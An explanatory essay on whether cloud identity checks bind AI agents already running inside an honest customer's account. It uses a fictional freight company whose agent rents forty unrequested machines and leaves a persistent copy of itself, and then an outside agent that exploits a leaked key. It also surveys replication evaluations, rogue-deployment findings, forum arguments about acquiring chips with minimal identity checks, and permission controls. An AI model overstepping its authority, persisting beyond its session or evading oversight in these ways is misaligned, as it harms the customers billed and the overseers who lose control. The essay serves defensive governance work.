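# Whether identity checks bind an AI agent already running inside a legitimate customer's cloud account

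## Cloud accounts, identity checks and the agent already inside

In cloud computing, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own computers, keep them in data centres and rent them out over a network by the hour or by the second. A customer must first open an account. The provider verifies the customer's identity at that point, and sometimes again later. Banks call this procedure know-your-customer, or KYC.

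An identity check applies to the person or company requesting a cloud account. An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks with little supervision, may never request one. It can run on machines that a legitimate customer already rents, either because the customer deployed it there or because it got in from outside. Whether an identity check binds such an agent at all depends first on how a cloud account works.

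### From sign-up to invoice

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), even AI developers often rent their computing power, because data centres are expensive to build and run more cheaply at scale. To open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, an ordinary company gives an email address and a password, enters contact details, accepts the customer agreement and adds a payment method. The step headed "identity verification" consists of entering a phone number and a code sent to that phone, and sometimes solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Some customers in India face extra checks. AWS says the account usually becomes active within minutes, but can take up to 24 hours.

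This check is fairly limited. AWS uses the phone number to verify identity and to confirm who owns the account, and its general list of steps doesn't include a passport or an extract from a company register. The bank that issued the payment card normally did ask for such documents, so the cloud provider is relying partly on the bank's checks.

Some providers ask for more, at least for some products. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* rules, a business may have to supply its legal name, registered address, registration number and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public records. An individual may have to photograph an original government identity document and take a selfie. The request can come long after the account opened, when a customer wants a particular product or model, and a customer who fails the check keeps its existing access. Stricter proposals would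 require providers to identify the directors and ultimate owners of very large buyers of computing power.

Once the account is active, its owner can create credentials, which are keys, tokens or roles that a cloud service accepts as proof that a request is authorised. The first credential, which AWS calls the root user, controls the whole account, and AWS advises customers not to use it for routine tasks. Customers instead create narrower credentials for employees and programs. From then on, a request to start a machine carries a credential, and the service checks whether it is valid and what it permits, without anyone having to enter a code from a phone again. Calling a model that the provider hosts works the same way. The customer's program sends text with a credential and receives text back.

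Cloud customers mostly pay after use. AWS measures what the customer uses, issues an invoice at the end of the month and by default charges the card on file, typically between the first and the fifth day of the following month. According to Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle*, some customers pay monthly, some pay whenever their charges reach a set amount, and some draw down a prepaid balance, while customers on invoiced billing pay afterwards by cheque or bank transfer. Unless the balance is prepaid, a machine can run for days or weeks before the customer pays for it.

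Heim and colleagues found from interviews and published privacy policies that cloud providers already hold customers' names, billing details and internet addresses, along with records of the hardware each customer requested and how long it ran. Providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data, by design, because confidentiality is part of what they sell. A provider can therefore know how many machines an account is using without knowing what program is running on them.

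### What an agent is, and why it holds credentials

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer makes an agent by wrapping the model in a program that runs a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of actions, and the model outputs one of them, such as a command to run or a request to a web service. The program executes it and sends back the result. The loop repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or something stops it.

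Moving an agent to another machine means moving this program. The model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produced, don't have to move with it, because the program can call a model that runs elsewhere. "Exfiltration" covers the unauthorised copying of either the program or the weights to machines outside the operator's control.

Organisations give agents credentials because the work requires them. An agent that repairs servers has to log in to servers, and one that runs experiments has to start machines. If a person carried out each step for the agent, the organisation would lose most of the labour savings. So it issues the agent its own credential or, more casually, lets it use an employee's. When they share a credential, the cloud service cannot easily distinguish the agent's requests from the employee's, because both arrive with the same key.

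### Three ways to get computing power

An agent acting outside its instructions could open its own cloud account, use the account of the organisation that deployed it, or use another organisation's account that it reached from outside. Only an agent that opens its own account has to get past an identity check at the start.

In a footnote to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more computing power to copy itself. They suggest that an identity check might stop it by ensuring that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

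*RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides some evidence on how well this would work. It tests the skills an AI system would need to spread copies of itself across the internet. One task is to sign up for an AWS account, with simulated email and text-message verification. Another is to fabricate an identity card and a matching selfie that can fool a simple KYC system. The institute tested seven leading models. They were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and starting machines of a suitable size, but they failed completely at the identity task, often drawing a crude card with a basic graphics library.

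That result looks encouraging, but only for the identity checks that guard financial services. The identity task stood in for those checks, and the institute's conclusion was about them. AWS sign-up, as Amazon describes it, doesn't require an identity card. An agent would still need a way to pay, so it would face a bank's identity check unless it had a stolen card or a human helper.

The result is also old. The AI Security Institute expected scores on the identity task to improve substantially as image generation got better. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model of early 2023 scored below 5% across 11 of these evaluations, while two models from summer 2025 scored above 60%. The tests are simplified, and passing them does not guarantee success against a real provider. Still, the models did best at obtaining money and computing power, the skills needed to open an account.

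A deployed agent is one that the account's owner put to work and that then acts outside its instructions. It faces none of these obstacles and needs no card or phone, because it already holds a working credential.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the research organisation METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where agents are probably most capable. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models and to non-public information about how they use and monitor them. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, though not the means to make them highly robust, and it expected the robustness to grow substantially within months. This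 is a judgement about what agents could do, and METR reached it under some constraint, since any company could have withdrawn silently and could redact its own non-public information. The agents in this scenario are inside the company from the beginning, so they never go through a sign-up page.

An arrived agent is one that reached an organisation's infrastructure from outside, either by copying itself there or by using the organisation's credentials from somewhere else. The organisation whose machines it uses is the host organisation. Such an agent has to deal with passwords, software flaws and network defences, but not the provider's identity check. The AI Security Institute found that the models of 2025 were weaker at this part of the process, struggling to install copies of themselves on new machines and to keep access to them. An agent that only uses a stolen key to rent machines has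 less to do, at least at first.

### One company, two agents

Tarnbrook Freight, an invented company, plans lorry routes. It opened its cloud account in 2022, passed every check the provider made, and told the truth throughout. It spends about $60,000 a month, partly on committed capacity, which is computing power it has already paid for. This capacity consists of four machines with AI chips that sit mostly idle at night. Its engineers use an agent whose credential lets it start and stop machines, read shipping data and call a hosted model.

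At six o'clock on Friday 5 June, an engineer asks the agent to reduce the error in the company's demand forecasts before a meeting on Monday. The four reserved machines are slow for the job, so the agent starts forty more in a region that Tarnbrook has never used. The account's quota, the maximum number of machines it may run at once, is high enough because the company asked for an increase during an earlier project. At an assumed $30 an hour each, the forty machines cost $1,200 an hour. By six on Monday morning they have cost $72,000, more than the company's whole bill for a normal month. The agent has also left a copy of its own program running on one of the reserved machines, at no extra charge, so that the experiments can continue after the engineer's session ends. The provider has received valid requests from a verified customer. If it bills as AWS does, it will charge Tarnbrook's card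 in the first days of July.

In September a Tarnbrook developer publishes some code and accidentally leaves an access key in it. An agent unknown to anyone at Tarnbrook finds the key. A criminal may be running the agent, or it may have escaped from another company. It uses the key to start machines and installs a copy of itself on one of them. Tarnbrook is now a host organisation, although no employee gave the agent a task and it appears on no list of the company's software. The provider starts the machines because the requests come with a valid key. If it rechecked Tarnbrook's customer file at that moment, it would find every detail correct.

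### What a control can do to an agent

The June episode can be explained without assuming that the agent wanted computing power for its own sake. It may have misread the request, or understood it and gone further than anyone wanted. An agent that collected machines to keep itself running would be more alarming, and METR is right to treat motive separately from means and opportunity, since motive affects what the agent will try next. But a misunderstanding can start the same forty machines at the same price, so "misbehaviour" here includes error and overreach as well as the deliberate pursuit of resources.

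A control can prevent, limit, reveal or attribute an action. It prevents an action by making it impossible. For example, Tarnbrook's agent could not have started machines in an unfamiliar region with a credential that was valid only in the usual one. A control limits an action by capping its scale, as a quota of ten machines would have held the cost to $300 an hour. It reveals an action by alerting somebody in time to respond, perhaps with a message to the engineer on Saturday morning. It attributes an action by connecting what happened, perhaps long afterwards, to a person or organisation that can answer for it.

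Heim and colleagues instead divide the subject by the cloud provider's job: securing infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers and their activities, and enforcing rules. The two schemes overlap only in part. They list attribution after an incident as one purpose of keeping records. Enforcement can limit an agent, but it is imprecise. In 2024 they judged that a provider could easily cut off an account but could not cut off one particular model inside it without looking at the customer's code or data. Tarnbrook's provider might therefore have to stop the lorry routes as well to stop the agent in September.

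Suppose that an account's owner passed the identity check honestly and that an agent already holds a working credential for the account. Does the check prevent what the agent does, limit it, reveal it, or only attribute it? Even attribution means something different in the two episodes. In June, the provider's records identify Tarnbrook, which is the agent's principal, the organisation it was working for. In September, they identify Tarnbrook again, but Tarnbrook is now the victim. The agent's principal, if it still has one, is someone whose identity Tarnbrook's provider may never have checked.

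## What an identity check does after the account is open

The provider checked Tarnbrook's identity in 2022, and the details it collected were still correct in both episodes of 2026. A provider could ask for more information and repeat the check. Whether that would help against an agent already inside the account depends on what the provider examines and what prompts it to check again.

### What providers collect, and what brings them back

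A provider collects claims from a customer and verifies some of them against something the customer doesn't control. A code sent to a phone proves that the customer holds the phone. A company register can show that a company exists and has the directors the customer named. Cloud companies differ in how much of this they do. The US Department of Commerce asked about current practice in September 2021 and received 21 comments. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, summarises them. According to the commenters, providers didn't all collect the same data, though they normally required an email address and a payment method.

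Once the account is open, starting forty machines doesn't trigger a second identity check. An ordinary customer may never face one unless it asks for a restricted product, such as the models that OpenAI reserves for verified organisations.

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a much more demanding rule for far fewer customers. They wanted the US government to make providers of AI computing power identify any customer that used about as much of it as OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its leading model at the time. They cited an estimate that this training cost $50 million, and they expected the threshold to catch only a handful of models at first. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

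A customer above the threshold would provide proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of directors. Its ultimate owners would give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers. The provider would check these details against government registries at home and abroad. It would also ask what the customer wanted the computing power for, although Egan and Heim admit that providers would struggle to verify the answer.

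The provider would then report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include a US sanctions listing, an unclear source of funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need. The government could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules.

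Several of the events that would prompt a provider to review a customer again concern how the customer uses its account rather than who it is. These include buying more than its stated project seemed to need, or a usage pattern that suggested it was training a model when it had said it would only run one. If nobody knew in advance how much chip time a customer would use in total, the provider would count the hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

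Egan and Heim wrote about developing AI models and set aside the large-scale running of finished ones. An agent is a finished model being run, so their scheme mostly wasn't designed for it, apart from the footnote about worm-like models.

### The Commerce Department's proposal and its fate

The rule that the Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024 covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of machines on which customers run their own software, and wasn't limited to very large buyers. US providers would have had to verify the identity only of foreign persons who opened or maintained an account, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds that providers would also have had to verify customers' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Providers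 would have had a year to build the necessary programme, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2024).

A provider would also have had to report to the department when it knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could aid malicious cyber activity. Another law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this definition could cover every sufficiently large model, and that the Secretary of Commerce would settle the technical details later. If an investigation found enough malicious use, the Secretary could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign persons or for customers from a particular country.

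The proposal let a provider apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it followed good security practice to deter abuse. Some commenters had objected that exemptions would defeat the purpose of the checks, but the department was prepared to accept abuse prevention as a substitute for knowing customers' names. When an agent is already running inside an honest customer's account, abuse prevention would probably do more good than the identity check.

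The rule doesn't seem to have become law. In February 2026, FR Tracker's page on *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) still listed it as proposed, with no effective date and no matching final rule. This is fairly weak evidence, because a tracking site could miss a final version. The proposal, which rested on two executive orders, has also lost part of its legal basis. The reports on AI training and the duties concerning resellers came from the October 2023 order on AI, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) was calling the "former" order by September 2025. The identity check for direct customers came from an older order of January 2021.

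There is no apparent replacement for the cloud rule either. The department's more recent work in this area concerns chips. In January 2026 it issued a final rule on export licences, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In March it withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

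Even a final rule would not have applied to Tarnbrook if it is an American company. If it is British, its American provider would have asked for its owners' names, and Tarnbrook would have supplied them.

### A truthful customer passes every time

The argument that identity checks don't bind an agent of this kind is that they examine only the customer, who answers truthfully and passes. The form doesn't cover the software the customer will be running four years later, so the result can't distinguish a company whose agent behaves from one whose agent doesn't. Repeating the check every month, or even every hour, would give the same result, because the agent's conduct doesn't change the company's name or owners.

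A stricter check doesn't help either, because it only gets better at catching lies, and Tarnbrook isn't lying. Some respondents to the Commerce Department in 2021 made a different criticism, that any such rule would be ineffective because skilled attackers would avoid verification. Better documents and fraud detection might answer that criticism, but they don't affect an agent that never has to prove who it is.

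The argument is right about prevention, but a defender of identity checks can still challenge it. It leaves open whether the check might reveal or attribute what the agent does, and it assumes that the provider looks only at identity and only when the account is opened.

### Someone to ring

The Commerce Department's main complaint was that investigators had trouble finding out who was responsible for attacks, even with legal powers to demand the information. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, attackers can register for a service briefly and then move to a replacement, and resellers abroad may not record who their customers are.

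A verified customer solves that problem, which helps in the June case. If the provider notices the forty machines at ten on Saturday morning, it can phone Tarnbrook, and somebody there can withdraw the agent's credential. Tarnbrook can also tell the provider whether the agent is broken, malicious or doing a big job, so the provider doesn't have to work that out itself.

How well this works depends on whether the phone number on file reaches the right person when the provider calls. It may belong to an employee who left in 2024, or to a finance office that is closed until Monday. The code sent at sign-up proved only that somebody could answer the phone on one day in 2022. For this purpose, testing an emergency contact every year would help a provider more than collecting the directors' passports.

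A verified customer also helps when a provider has to decide whether to shut a model down. The forum post *How do you shut down an escaped model?* asks whether AWS administrators would respond sensibly to a call about a rogue model running on AWS, and whether they would have the legal right to shut it down. If the account were in a false name, the provider would have to decide alone, but in September it can ask Tarnbrook, which has good reason to want a program it never installed removed from its machines.

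But the check still hasn't identified the agent's principal. Contract and liability law determine whether Tarnbrook must also pay for what happened under its name. In both episodes, the contact details are useless until somebody notices the machines, and the identity check doesn't alert anybody to them.

### When the agent has to leave

Suppose that Tarnbrook withdraws the credential on Saturday, shuts down the forty machines and finds the copy on the reserved machine. An agent that was only trying to improve a forecast would stop there. An agent that wanted computing power for its own sake would need somewhere else to run, and if it tried to open its own account, it would face an identity check for the first time. An identity check that didn't prevent misuse inside Tarnbrook's account could therefore still hinder the agent's escape.

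In 2024, researchers on an AI safety forum debated how high this barrier is, in response to a post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. The post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), worried about AI systems that could copy themselves to new machines and adapt to attempts to stop them. In Segerie's scenario, an agent opens an AWS account, pays for a virtual machine, installs the model's weights on it and repeats the process. If a chip costs $1 an hour, the agent's ability to continue depends largely on whether it can keep earning $1 an hour.

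Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, was sceptical. In a reply on his forum page, *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, he argued that the more labour such agents had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He asked whether the agents were supposed to get money from crime and then buy computing power legitimately. He thought the crimes would be hard to prevent, but that the payments for computing power were "relatively easy to stop".

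Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat modelling and risk assessment at METR, disagreed. He said he could buy or rent AI chips "with extremely minimal KYC from tons of different places". An agent could recruit people to buy chips in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or have someone set up a sham AI start-up. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep theirs lax to attract AI talent. Wijk thought the world could keep such agents from getting most of the chip supply, but that stopping them from getting any chips would take an absurd effort.

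Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also doubted that anyone could easily restrict legitimate rental tightly. A government would have to control the rental of single machines with eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Greenblatt guessed that a large model might fit on eight to twelve such machines, which would cost $240 to $360 an hour at the $30 an hour assumed for each of Tarnbrook's machines. Another participant said they had rented three of these machines the week before without any identity check.

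Wijk's argument was stronger about conditions at the time. The comments to the Commerce Department support him on how little identifying information providers ask for, and the rule that might have changed this for foreign customers seems never to have taken effect. Ngo's claim is more persuasive about what governments could do if they made a serious effort, though even then an agent would need only one provider that didn't ask for identification.

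Both sides were mostly discussing agents that have to buy, rent or steal computing power. Tarnbrook's agent in June had it from the start. A participant raised a closer case, in which an AI company might give its own systems wide powers with few controls, and Wijk agreed that his argument covered only rogue agents operating independently. The sceptical comment that began the exchange also rated misaligned models that people deliberately deploy on sensitive tasks as much more concerning than runaway ones. The difficulty of renting a machine matters to a deployed agent only after it has lost the account it was working in.

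### Watching what the customer does

Banks must keep checking on customers after an account opens. US law, as Egan and Heim summarise it, requires financial institutions to identify customers and their owners, assess the risk they pose, examine the riskier ones more closely, monitor them continuously (usually called continuing or ongoing due diligence) and report suspicious activity to the government. For example, a bank that knows its customer as a village bakery can ask questions when large transfers start to arrive from abroad, because they don't fit what it knows about the bakery, even though the business and its owner are the same.

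A cloud provider could treat Tarnbrook in the same way. The company plans lorry routes and has four AI machines, so forty more in an unfamiliar region on a Friday evening would be out of character. The same review would help in September, because it doesn't depend on who holds the key. The Commerce Department proposed something similar for foreign users, in a programme that the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024) describes as including monitoring and reporting as well as verification.

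This is the best reply to the argument, but anyone who relies on it concedes that the provider catches the agent by comparing the account's conduct with what it expects. Identity helps to set that expectation, because a provider that knows Tarnbrook plans lorry routes can judge the forty machines better than one that has only an email address. But the account's past use would supply a similar baseline, perhaps a better one, and the provider could learn it without knowing the company's name. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to pause the training of dangerous models, class KYC with the measures that block violations in advance and leave later discovery to audits and reviews of usage logs.

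The comparison with banks is imperfect. A bank sees a payment's amount, sender and recipient, which is most of what it needs to judge the payment. A cloud provider sees that a machine is running, but usually not what it is doing. Time also matters more for the cloud provider, because Tarnbrook's agent costs $28,800 a day, whereas the bakery's bank can perhaps take a week over its questions.

Banks also monitor their customers because regulators punish them if they don't. Egan and Heim write that US regulators failed to enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. By 2022, compliance with financial-crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion a year. When Egan and Heim wrote, no comparable body policed access to cloud computing. A provider that voluntarily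 adopted continuing due diligence would bear the cost itself and would annoy some good customers by flagging harmless bursts of activity.

### Coming back when the account grows

Warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold are practical because providers already count hours of chip use for billing. They can apply the threshold without inspecting anything the customer runs. An agent that kept adding machines would eventually reach one of these levels, and a person would then review the customer's file again.

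If training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, the first warning for this threshold would come at roughly $25 million. Tarnbrook's agent, spending $1,200 an hour, would need more than two years to reach it. Over its weekend, the agent spent about a seven-hundredth of the full $50 million. Price is only a rough measure of computation, but no reasonable correction would close a gap that large.

The threshold also misses agents inside the largest accounts. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, and they consider this an advantage because it clearly separates the leading AI developers from other customers. But a leading developer crosses the threshold through its own legitimate work, identifies itself and passes the check. If an agent then diverts forty of the developer's rented machines, it adds almost nothing to a total the provider has already reviewed.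 The small rogue deployments inside AI companies that METR describes would be hard to detect this way.

A much lower threshold would catch the June agent, but the provider would also have to review many ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim themselves warn that monitoring all AI computing would produce too much information to be useful. A relative threshold seems more promising, such as a review whenever an account reaches five times its normal use. Tarnbrook went from four AI machines to forty-four in an evening. But the provider would then be responding to unusual growth, and the identity file would be of little use beyond the phone number.

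Some agents would stay below almost any threshold. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that run on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents. The text files that give such an agent its character total about 50 kilobytes. To replicate, the agent has to copy them to a server and get OpenClaw running there. A cheap server may be enough if OpenClaw calls a model hosted elsewhere.

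Customers can also adapt to a published limit. US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split larger sums across days and accounts, which is known as "structuring". Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try something similar with computing power, and suggest that providers share information to detect when one customer is behind several accounts. This would work against a company that hides behind shell companies, but not against an agent that used stolen keys to run a few machines in each of thirty businesses' accounts, because those accounts would belong to unrelated, honest customers.

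### Do strict checks push agents into other people's accounts?

A critic could go further and say that strict checks do harm. If opening an account becomes harder, an existing account becomes more valuable to anyone who can't open one. Attackers, whether people or agents, would then put more effort into stealing keys from companies like Tarnbrook.

The mechanism is plausible, but no study seems to measure it. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of evasion. Egan and Heim report that bank customers became more evasive after the 1985 penalty, and that shell companies have made enforcement harder in recent years. Some commenters told the Commerce Department that its power to restrict foreign accounts might send customers to providers based in other countries. This evidence supports the general idea that people look for ways around a new barrier, but it doesn't show whether, or how often,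 they turn to the accounts of honest customers.

There are also reasons to expect a modest effect. Somebody else pays when an agent uses a stolen key, so an agent without money will prefer one however easy sign-up is. A stricter check changes the choice only for an agent that has money and would otherwise have opened an account. That agent could still go to a laxer provider or pay a human go-between, as Wijk described. Moving into Tarnbrook's account would also be riskier than having its own, because the owner may notice the bill.

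Researchers could test the objection by comparing key thefts before and after a provider tightened its sign-up process. Without such a comparison, the objection gives providers much more reason to protect credentials better whenever they make checks stricter than to leave the checks as they are.

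## How the agent comes to act with the customer's permissions

When Tarnbrook's agent requested its first extra machine that Friday evening, the provider had to decide whose credential came with the request (authentication) and whether that credential permitted the action (authorisation). A cloud service makes both decisions in a fraction of a second, and neither involves the documents or phone number that Tarnbrook supplied in 2022.

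### One request for one machine

If the provider is AWS, the program that runs the agent uses a secret key to sign the request for a machine. According to *How an IAM Request Actually Gets Authorized*, a decodeops blog explainer on AWS's permission system, the signature shows who is calling, and a separate step decides what the caller may do. The requested action has a fixed name, `ec2:RunInstances`.

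AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes how AWS next compares the facts that accompany the request with the customer's policies, which are written rules about who may do what. In one AWS example, these facts include the role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on), whether the sign-in used a second factor, the time, the network address, and labels for a department and a project. AWS refuses the action unless a policy allows it, and an explicit denial overrides any permission (AWS, 2025). The default refusal does not apply to the root user.

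AWS can't tell from any of those facts whether a person, a scheduled script or a language model sent the request. The second factor comes closest, because a person normally types the code, but an agent can then act inside the session its user has opened. AWS acknowledges in its guidance on agents that its rules can't distinguish AI-driven actions from human ones unless something adds a marker to the request.

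In June, Tarnbrook's policy allowed new machines in any region, so every request passed. The policy applied the same way whether the account already had four machines or forty-three, because the quota tracks the running total.

### Whose credential the agent uses

Many agents use an employee's credentials. A coding assistant on a developer's laptop uses whatever credentials are configured there, and AWS says these often belong to an administrator or to a role meant for production systems. Companies gave those roles broad permissions because they trusted a person to judge when to use them. The agent can start anything the employee can start, and the logs record the employee's role.

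The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) objects to this arrangement because it destroys accountability. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that an agent running under a user's account can impersonate the user. If Tarnbrook's agent had worked this way, the logs would have shown an engineer starting machines all evening. Disabling the credential would have locked out the engineer as well as the agent.

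In June, Tarnbrook used a standing service account, a credential made for the agent and always valid. An agent on AgentCore, AWS's hosting platform for agents, gets something similar called an "execution role". AWS says the role's permissions cover everything the agent does, and the platform's settings can't narrow them for a particular job. So an agent that is only looking up a late lorry still has permission to start machines. A sample log entry from AWS includes the role and the agent service that made the call. This distinguishes the agent from an engineer, but may not show which agent acted if several share the role. Revoking access is less disruptive than with borrowed credentials. When an administrator attaches an explicit denial to the role, the agent's next request fails and the engineers can keep working, but every other agent on that role stops too.

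In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and gets short-lived permissions for one task. The program running the agent requests temporary credentials from AWS and attaches an extra policy to them. The agent can then do only what both the role and the extra policy allow. In AWS's sample code, the credentials are read-only and last an hour. For the forecasting job, Tarnbrook could have issued credentials that covered the shipping data and the four reserved machines. The logs would show a named session, marked as AI if the program added that label. Revocation is partly automatic because the credentials expire.

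This is the best of the three, but if the agent can run its own commands alongside the program that requests credentials, it may be able to request a fresh set without the extra policy and get everything the role permits. The role itself therefore has to be narrow. Another solution is to keep the credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on agents' permissions, describes a system called SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks that a user approved the operation and then carries it out itself.

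Withdrawing a credential also doesn't switch off machines that are already running. Tarnbrook's forty machines would keep adding to the bill until somebody shut them down. The copy on the reserved machine might keep some access, because AWS customers can attach a role to a machine, and programs on that machine can use that role. Zhou and Zhang raise the related problem that when one agent hands work to another, the second can continue after the first has changed its plan.

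Many companies probably fall short of the third arrangement. AWS ranks customers' handling of agents by maturity. At the lowest level, customers use shared keys and broad permissions, their logs don't clearly separate agents from people, and they have no way to revoke access. At the second level, each agent has its own role.

### Marking the agent's requests

AWS has built a partial remedy for borrowed credentials that relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format agents use to call outside tools. AWS runs several MCP servers, which pass an agent's request to the right AWS service. According to AWS, the servers use the customer's own credentials, and the customer needs the same permissions as for a direct call.

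AWS launched four of these servers in preview in late 2025, and they now add two labels to every request they forward. One label marks the request as coming through an AWS-run MCP server, and the other identifies the server. AWS gives a sample rule that stops an agent from deleting stored files but lets it read them, while the employee whose credentials it uses can still do both. Tarnbrook could write a similar rule about starting machines. A caller can't forge the labels because AWS adds them itself. A customer that runs its own MCP server has to add equivalent labels in its own code and trust that nobody has altered that code.

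The labels improve the logs too. AWS's sample entry still shows the developer's role, but an extra field names the MCP server if the customer has switched on the right category of logging. Some agents connect through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing a password. For these agents, AWS also records when the user authorised the connection, and later calls carry a reference to that sign-in. *OAuth support for the AWS MCP*, an AWS notice reposted on thenote.app, adds that administrators can revoke the agent's tokens.

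But the labels depend on the agent using the MCP server, and many agents can also run commands in a terminal. Those commands go straight to AWS with the employee's credentials and no label. If Tarnbrook had forbidden labelled requests to start machines, its agent could still have started them from the terminal. This could happen without the agent trying to evade the rule, because coding assistants routinely use the terminal. AWS acknowledges this limit and recommends either narrowing the underlying role's permissions, which apply by both routes, or removing terminal access from agents that don't need it.

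### Permissions for work that nobody has planned

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions its work requires. A developer can work out what an ordinary program needs by reading the code and listing every call it makes. This doesn't work for an agent, which chooses its actions while it runs. Zhou and Zhang point out that the plan is often incomplete when the user grants the authority, and that different routes to the same goal need different permissions. Tarnbrook's engineer asked for a smaller forecasting error. The agent could have cleaned the data, trained a modest model overnight on the reserved machines, or rented forty more machines, and the engineer never chose among these options.

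AWS advises customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it holds, and to ask how much damage would follow. An agent that can start any machine in any region can spend up to the account's quota. If it can start only small machines in one region, it can still do most of its daily work, but the most it could spend over a weekend is far lower. AWS also warns that permissions pile up, because developers add them as an agent gains new tools and rarely remove the old ones. It recommends reviewing permissions every quarter.

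Some researchers would instead tie the permissions to the agent's plan. MiniScope, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, selects permissions to cover the plan an agent proposes. That would have revealed the plan to rent the forty machines before the agent carried it out, but a person or another system would still have had to judge whether renting them was sensible.

### Raising limits and approving machines

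Narrow permissions are of little use if the agent can widen them, and AWS lists allowing this among common mistakes. Unless its role has a permissions boundary, AWS's term for a limit on what a role can do, an agent may be able to create or change permission policies and so give itself more power. The customer's security team sets the boundary, and the role can't exceed it whatever its other policies allow. A large customer can also set a limit on a whole account from outside that account.

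The same separation should apply to spending. An agent that may start machines shouldn't also be able to request a higher quota, edit the budget or approve its own requests. In a small company one engineer may well hold all of these rights, and an agent that borrows the engineer's credentials then holds them too. Separating these rights is probably the easiest improvement for a company like Tarnbrook to make, because an agent that plans routes or improves forecasts almost never needs to change a spending limit.

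A company can also require a person to approve new machines. The engineer would have seen the request for forty machines and its price that Friday, and would surely have asked a question before agreeing. Approval works well here because Tarnbrook rarely needs new machines. If the agent asked permission for every file it opened, the engineer would soon stop reading the requests. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals send so many sign-in prompts that the victim accepts one.

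AWS also wants companies to approve fewer agent actions by hand. In December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Garman, complained that many companies still approve agents' actions one at a time, which limits the agents' usefulness, according to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. He announced a service called Greenlight, which is meant to derive rules from a company's processes and security policies and enforce them outside the agent's own environment. That seems sensible for routine work, but I would not expect rules derived from a company's past processes to cover an experiment it has never run.

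An approval can also last too long. Zhou and Zhang note that a delayed operation may outlive its approval, and SUDP deals with this by tying each approval to a description of one operation. By contrast, with AWS's new Credential Broker, which gives agents access to systems outside AWS, the user approves access once and the broker then renews the agent's tokens in the background until the task is done, according to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*. This is convenient, but an approval given on Friday evening could still be in force on Sunday night.

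### What exists and what is only proposed

NIST has published no standard for agents, but in February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to show how existing standards could apply to agents. Besides OAuth, they consider SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. They also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

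Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November 2026 the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as potential and was collecting comments. (The page now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper wrote "AI".) The planned work covers agents inside an organisation but not external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help Tarnbrook with its own agent in June, but it doesn't address the unknown agent that appeared in September.

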